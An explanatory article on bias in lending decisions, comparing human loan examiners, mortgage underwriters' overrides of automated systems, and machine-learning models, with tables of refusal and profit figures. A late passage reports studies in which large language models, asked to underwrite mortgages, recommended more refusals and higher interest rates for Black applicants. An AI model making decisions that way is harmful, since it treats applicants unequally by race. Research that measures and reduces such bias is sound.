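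Marginal loans to women and men earned about the same, although comparing averages would have suggested bias against women. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly £230 to £910 for immigrants and £30 to £670 for older applicants, and some alternative calculations gave estimates too imprecise to be statistically significant. The profit figures leave out the cost of making and servicing loans, but that cost would have to differ by hundreds of pounds between groups to explain the results.

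Marginal borrowers as a whole, those whom examiners came closest to refusing, earned the lender £334 each, compared with £267 for the average borrower. This suggests that examiners were not choosing borrowers for their long-run profit at all.

### A bonus that penalised early default

Examiners received a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Most of the lender's profit came later. Borrowers could top up their loans after a month in good standing, and many did so repeatedly over the next year or two. Repayment of the first loan accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

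Dobbie and colleagues argue that this mismatch produces bias even when examiners aren't prejudiced. In their model, an examiner's bonus from a loan is proportional to its expected long-run profit, but the proportion depends on the applicant's group. Suppose an examiner lends only if the expected bonus is at least £1. If each £100 of expected long-run profit adds 50p to the bonus for native-born applicants and 13p for immigrants, the examiner requires an expected profit of £200 from native-born applicants and about £770 from immigrants.

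The link would be weaker for people with unsteady incomes, who may miss an early payment and still be good customers for years. The researchers suggest that immigrants and older applicants had less cash to fall back on, but they don't have the income and spending records to check this.

They offer three pieces of evidence for the argument:

- Marginal immigrants defaulted on their first loan about as often as marginal native-born borrowers, as one would expect if examiners applied the same standard to early default.
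- Examiners ranked applicants well by their risk of early default and badly by long-run profit. More experienced examiners were slightly better at predicting default and relatively worse on profit, so they seem to have learned what the bonus rewarded.
- Immigrants and older applicants had higher predicted profits than others with the same predicted risk of early default.

The first result is weak because the 95% confidence interval around the estimated 2.5-percentage-point difference in default rates runs from about 25 points lower for immigrants to 20 points higher. The third has the right sign but seems too small to explain the £570 gap. If the bonus fully explained the bias, marginal borrowers from both groups would have the same risk of early default, and the gap would have to come from differences in profit between people with equal risk. In the researchers' predictions, that difference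 averages only £38 for immigrants. It may be larger among marginal applicants, and statistical predictions tend to understate extremes, but other causes remain possible.

Simple prejudice is not an obvious alternative explanation, because immigrants usually dealt with examiners of their own background and the examiners tended to be older themselves. The bonus also fits the direction of the errors better than a general dislike of risk would.

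This lender did link pay to repayment, a practice that improved loan officers' decisions in the Indian experiment, but the lender measured repayment too early. Waiting longer would have been difficult because 62% of examiners left within six months.

### A model trained on long-run profit

Dobbie and colleagues then trained boosted decision trees to predict the lender's long-run profit from each applicant, and a second model to predict early default. To compare the models with examiners, they started with the loans approved by the most lenient fifth of examiners and removed the loans that a model ranked worst. They then compared the remaining loans with those of stricter examiners, who had seen similar applicants. This method uses only loans whose outcomes the lender had observed.

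The second most lenient fifth of examiners had a refusal rate 8.5 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth. The table shows the effects of those extra refusals, and what the lender would have gained by choosing the same number of refusals in other ways. The default column uses the model trained on default, and the profit column uses the model trained on profit.

| Who or what chose the refusals | Change in default rate | Change in profit per applicant |
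|---|---|---|
| Stricter examiners | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| Credit score | −0.5 points | +£9 |
| Model without nationality, age or gender | −3.9 points | +£33 |
| Model with all characteristics | −4.8 points | +£38 |

Examiners were much better than the credit score at avoiding default, so their discretion added something. But they cost the lender money by refusing many applicants who would have been profitable.

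Removing nationality, age and gender from the model cost the lender only about £5 per applicant. Among borrowers with the same predicted profit, actual profits did not differ by group, so the researchers found no sign that the model was biased.

They also estimate that replacing examiners with the model would raise profit per applicant by £163 for marginal decisions and £55 for all decisions, which are 61% and 21% of the average profit of £267 per borrower. These estimates are less reliable than the table because they include people who never got a loan. For those people, the researchers assume that the model predicts profit perfectly and that examiners knew nothing beyond the recorded data.

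Decisions that earn the lender more profit may not make applicants better off. At interest rates of about 600%, a refusal may spare someone an expensive debt. Dobbie and colleagues do not estimate the effect on borrowers' welfare.

### Mortgage lenders' overrides in the United States

Unlike the UK examiners, US mortgage lenders usually have a model's recommendation when they decide. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages, and the Federal Housing Administration, which insures them, each provide an automated underwriting system. The system recommends approval or refusal without using the applicant's race or neighbourhood, and an underwriter at the lender makes the final decision.

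Bhutta and colleagues used confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Their published rates allow a rough calculation of how overrides changed the number of refusals.

| Per 1,000 applicants | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends refusal | 50 | 140 | 90 |
| Lender approves some of these | −21 | −56 | −35 |
| Lender refuses others that the system would approve | +53 | +91 | +38 |
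| Final refusals | 82 | 175 | 93 |

Most of the racial gap was already present in the system's recommendations. Officers narrowed it when they approved applicants recommended for refusal, mainly because more Black applicants had that recommendation. But they widened it by about as much when they refused applicants recommended for approval.

These totals compare applicants with very different finances. Black applicants' average credit score, for example, was about 40 points lower than white applicants'. The next table shows how many percentage points higher each group's refusal rate was than white applicants' as the researchers narrow the comparison.

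| Comparison with white applicants | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also similar finances, loan, county and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| As above, where the system recommended approval | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| As above, where the system recommended refusal | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The fall from 4.3 to 2.0 points partly reflects policy overrides, in which lenders apply their own rules, such as a higher minimum credit score than the system requires. By this comparison, unequal treatment in the final decision accounts for at most the remaining 2.0 points. A study of Boston mortgages by Munnell and colleagues (1996) found a gap of about 8 points.

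The last two rows show that the remaining gap appears in both kinds of override. Lenders were more likely to refuse Black applicants whom the system would have approved, and less likely to approve those it would have refused.

### How much of the remaining gap is discretion

Bhutta and colleagues think even 2 points is too high, because underwriters see facts missing from the data, such as an applicant's cash reserves. The automated systems use some of these facts, so the researchers can look for their effect on the systems' recommendations. Among applicants with similar recorded finances, the systems recommended refusal 1.5 points more often for Black applicants than for white ones. Since the systems ignore race, Black applicants must have looked riskier on something the researchers could not see. But the gap was only 0.2 points for Asian applicants and zero for Hispanic applicants, so this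 explanation is less convincing for them.

The researchers also compared the 100 largest lenders. Lenders that were strict with white applicants had the largest unexplained racial gaps, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. One would expect this pattern if strict lenders set tougher requirements for everyone and fewer minority applicants met them.

But unequal discretion could also produce this pattern. Suppose one lender's underwriters use their judgement to refuse 2% of white applicants, another's refuse 10%, and both are 30% more likely to refuse a similar Black applicant. The gaps in refusal rates will be 0.6 and 3 percentage points, so the stricter lender has the larger gap even though both are proportionally as biased. The correlation therefore can't show whether strict rules or biased judgement caused the gaps.

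Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or problems verifying information. These can be genuine obstacles, but they can also result from poor service. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. An underwriter who treats all complete files equally would still refuse more Black applicants if other staff gave those applicants less help completing their files.

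Estimates of discrimination in this market vary widely. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that between 2009 and 2015 lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable others, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. That research did not adjust for credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues did, and found that the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at online lenders than elsewhere. Either staff at online lenders still overrode recommendations unequally, or much of the gap comes from something other than personal contact.

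Bhutta and colleagues also cite Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2023), who used the timing of loan closings within each month to attribute at least half of a 7-point gap between Black and white applicants to unequal treatment. Applicants' risk should not depend on the date, so a gap that changes over the month suggests that something other than risk affects decisions.

These findings don't show whether the overrides made money. The mortgage data do not include profits, and government guarantees cover much of the loss from default, so the researchers could not use the outcome test. Strict lenders' borrowers fell 60 days behind less often, even after adjustment for their recorded finances, but the extra refusals may still have been unprofitable.

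### Reviewers who favoured women

Unequal treatment can also favour a group that often faces discrimination. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, found that reviewers at an Asian microloan platform favoured women. The platform assigned applications to reviewers at random, and they assessed them without a model. Loans averaged about $450 and lasted one to eight months.

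The researchers separate two kinds of bias. Preference-based bias means requiring less of one group, such as accepting a woman with an 80% chance of repaying but requiring 85% from a man. Belief-based bias means judging people by beliefs about their group, which may or may not be accurate. Women on this platform did generally repay better than men.

Repeat applications help distinguish the two because belief-based bias should fade as a borrower builds a record, while preference-based bias should persist. After a man has repaid several loans on time, his record should matter more to a reviewer than a belief about men in general. Hu and colleagues built a statistical model of how reviewers learn from each borrower's record and found both kinds of bias.

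The platform had once approved every applicant for a period, so the researchers could observe outcomes that lenders rarely see. They used these loans to estimate how applicants whom reviewers refused would have repaid.

In the simulations, removing either kind of bias raised the platform's profit. The abstract attributes the increase to approving more borrowers who repay, especially men, while the introduction attributes it to approving fewer borrowers who default, especially women. Both changes could happen at once, but the first would increase the number of people who get loans and the second would reduce it.

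Removing the biases also narrowed the gap in true positive rates, the share of each group's good borrowers who get a loan. Equal true positive rates are a different standard from equal profit on marginal loans, and the two can conflict. If a lender applies the same cut-off to two groups and more of one group's good borrowers narrowly miss it, a smaller share of that group's good borrowers will get loans. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (2025) applies six common definitions of fairness and finds that they lead to markedly different conclusions.

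### What a model learns from biased decisions

A model trained on the microloan reviewers' work could learn different things depending on what it predicts. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have identical files, and 80 in each group would repay.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by reviewers | 90 | 60 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 74 | 54 |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 92.5% | 67.5% |
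| Repayment rate among approved borrowers | 82% | 90% |

A model that predicts the reviewers' decisions will learn to favour women, but one that predicts repayment from the approved loans will learn to favour men. The approved men look safer because reviewers were pickier about which men to approve. Only a model trained on all 200 applicants would learn that the two groups are equally good risks.

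Hu and colleagues trained models on the reviewers' approved loans and on simulated data without the reviewers' biases. They conclude that machine learning can reduce both kinds of bias, and that removing bias from the training data helps further. A model trained on biased decisions may therefore be fairer than the people who made them but still somewhat biased. Lu and Zhang found that gender gaps narrowed when reviewers saw a model's reasons, which suggests that the way people use a model also matters.

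Training a model to predict the wrong outcome can create bias even with complete data. If the UK lender had trained its model on early default, the model could have rejected profitable immigrant applicants for the same reason the examiners did, even without copying the examiners' decisions.

Language models can show bias without training on a lender's records. Researchers gave them real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* that telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the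 gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This is much simpler than asking officers to spot each biased recommendation, though it may work less well when a file only hints at race.

### Whether overrides correct the bias

Discrimination at work can damage someone's credit record, and a model that ignores race will still take that record into account. Officers could in principle correct such bias one application at a time. For example, a mortgage underwriter might learn that an applicant's old missed payments followed an unfair dismissal, and approve a loan that the model would refuse.

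The mortgage data are the closest test, and they don't show this happening. Among similar applicants whom the model recommended refusing, lenders approved Black applicants less often than white ones. Some underwriters may have made corrections of this kind, but other decisions outweighed them. The UK and microloan studies can't test overrides because their examiners and reviewers had no model recommendation to override.

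Sending the model's least certain cases to officers may not help either. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that past discrimination can leave some groups with thin credit histories, which make predictions about them less certain. If a model is uncertain about 10% of applicants in one group and 25% in another, and officers decide those cases without seeing the prediction, the second group will face longer waits and inconsistent decisions two and a half times as often.

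It would benefit only if officers judged uncertain cases better than the model did. At the US car lender, underwriters fell furthest behind the automated system on the loans that were hardest to predict. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show officers the uncertain prediction with a warning, but their argument is mainly legal, and they do not test it on a lender's data.

A lender could check whether its officers correct a biased model. If the model overstates a group's risk, loans that officers approve by overriding the model should default less often in that group than among other applicants with the same score. Officers who recognise the error should also approve that group's applicants more often at that score. The lender would need to assign applications to officers at random and compare strict officers with lenient ones, because a low default rate could otherwise mean that officers approved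 only the group's safest applicants.
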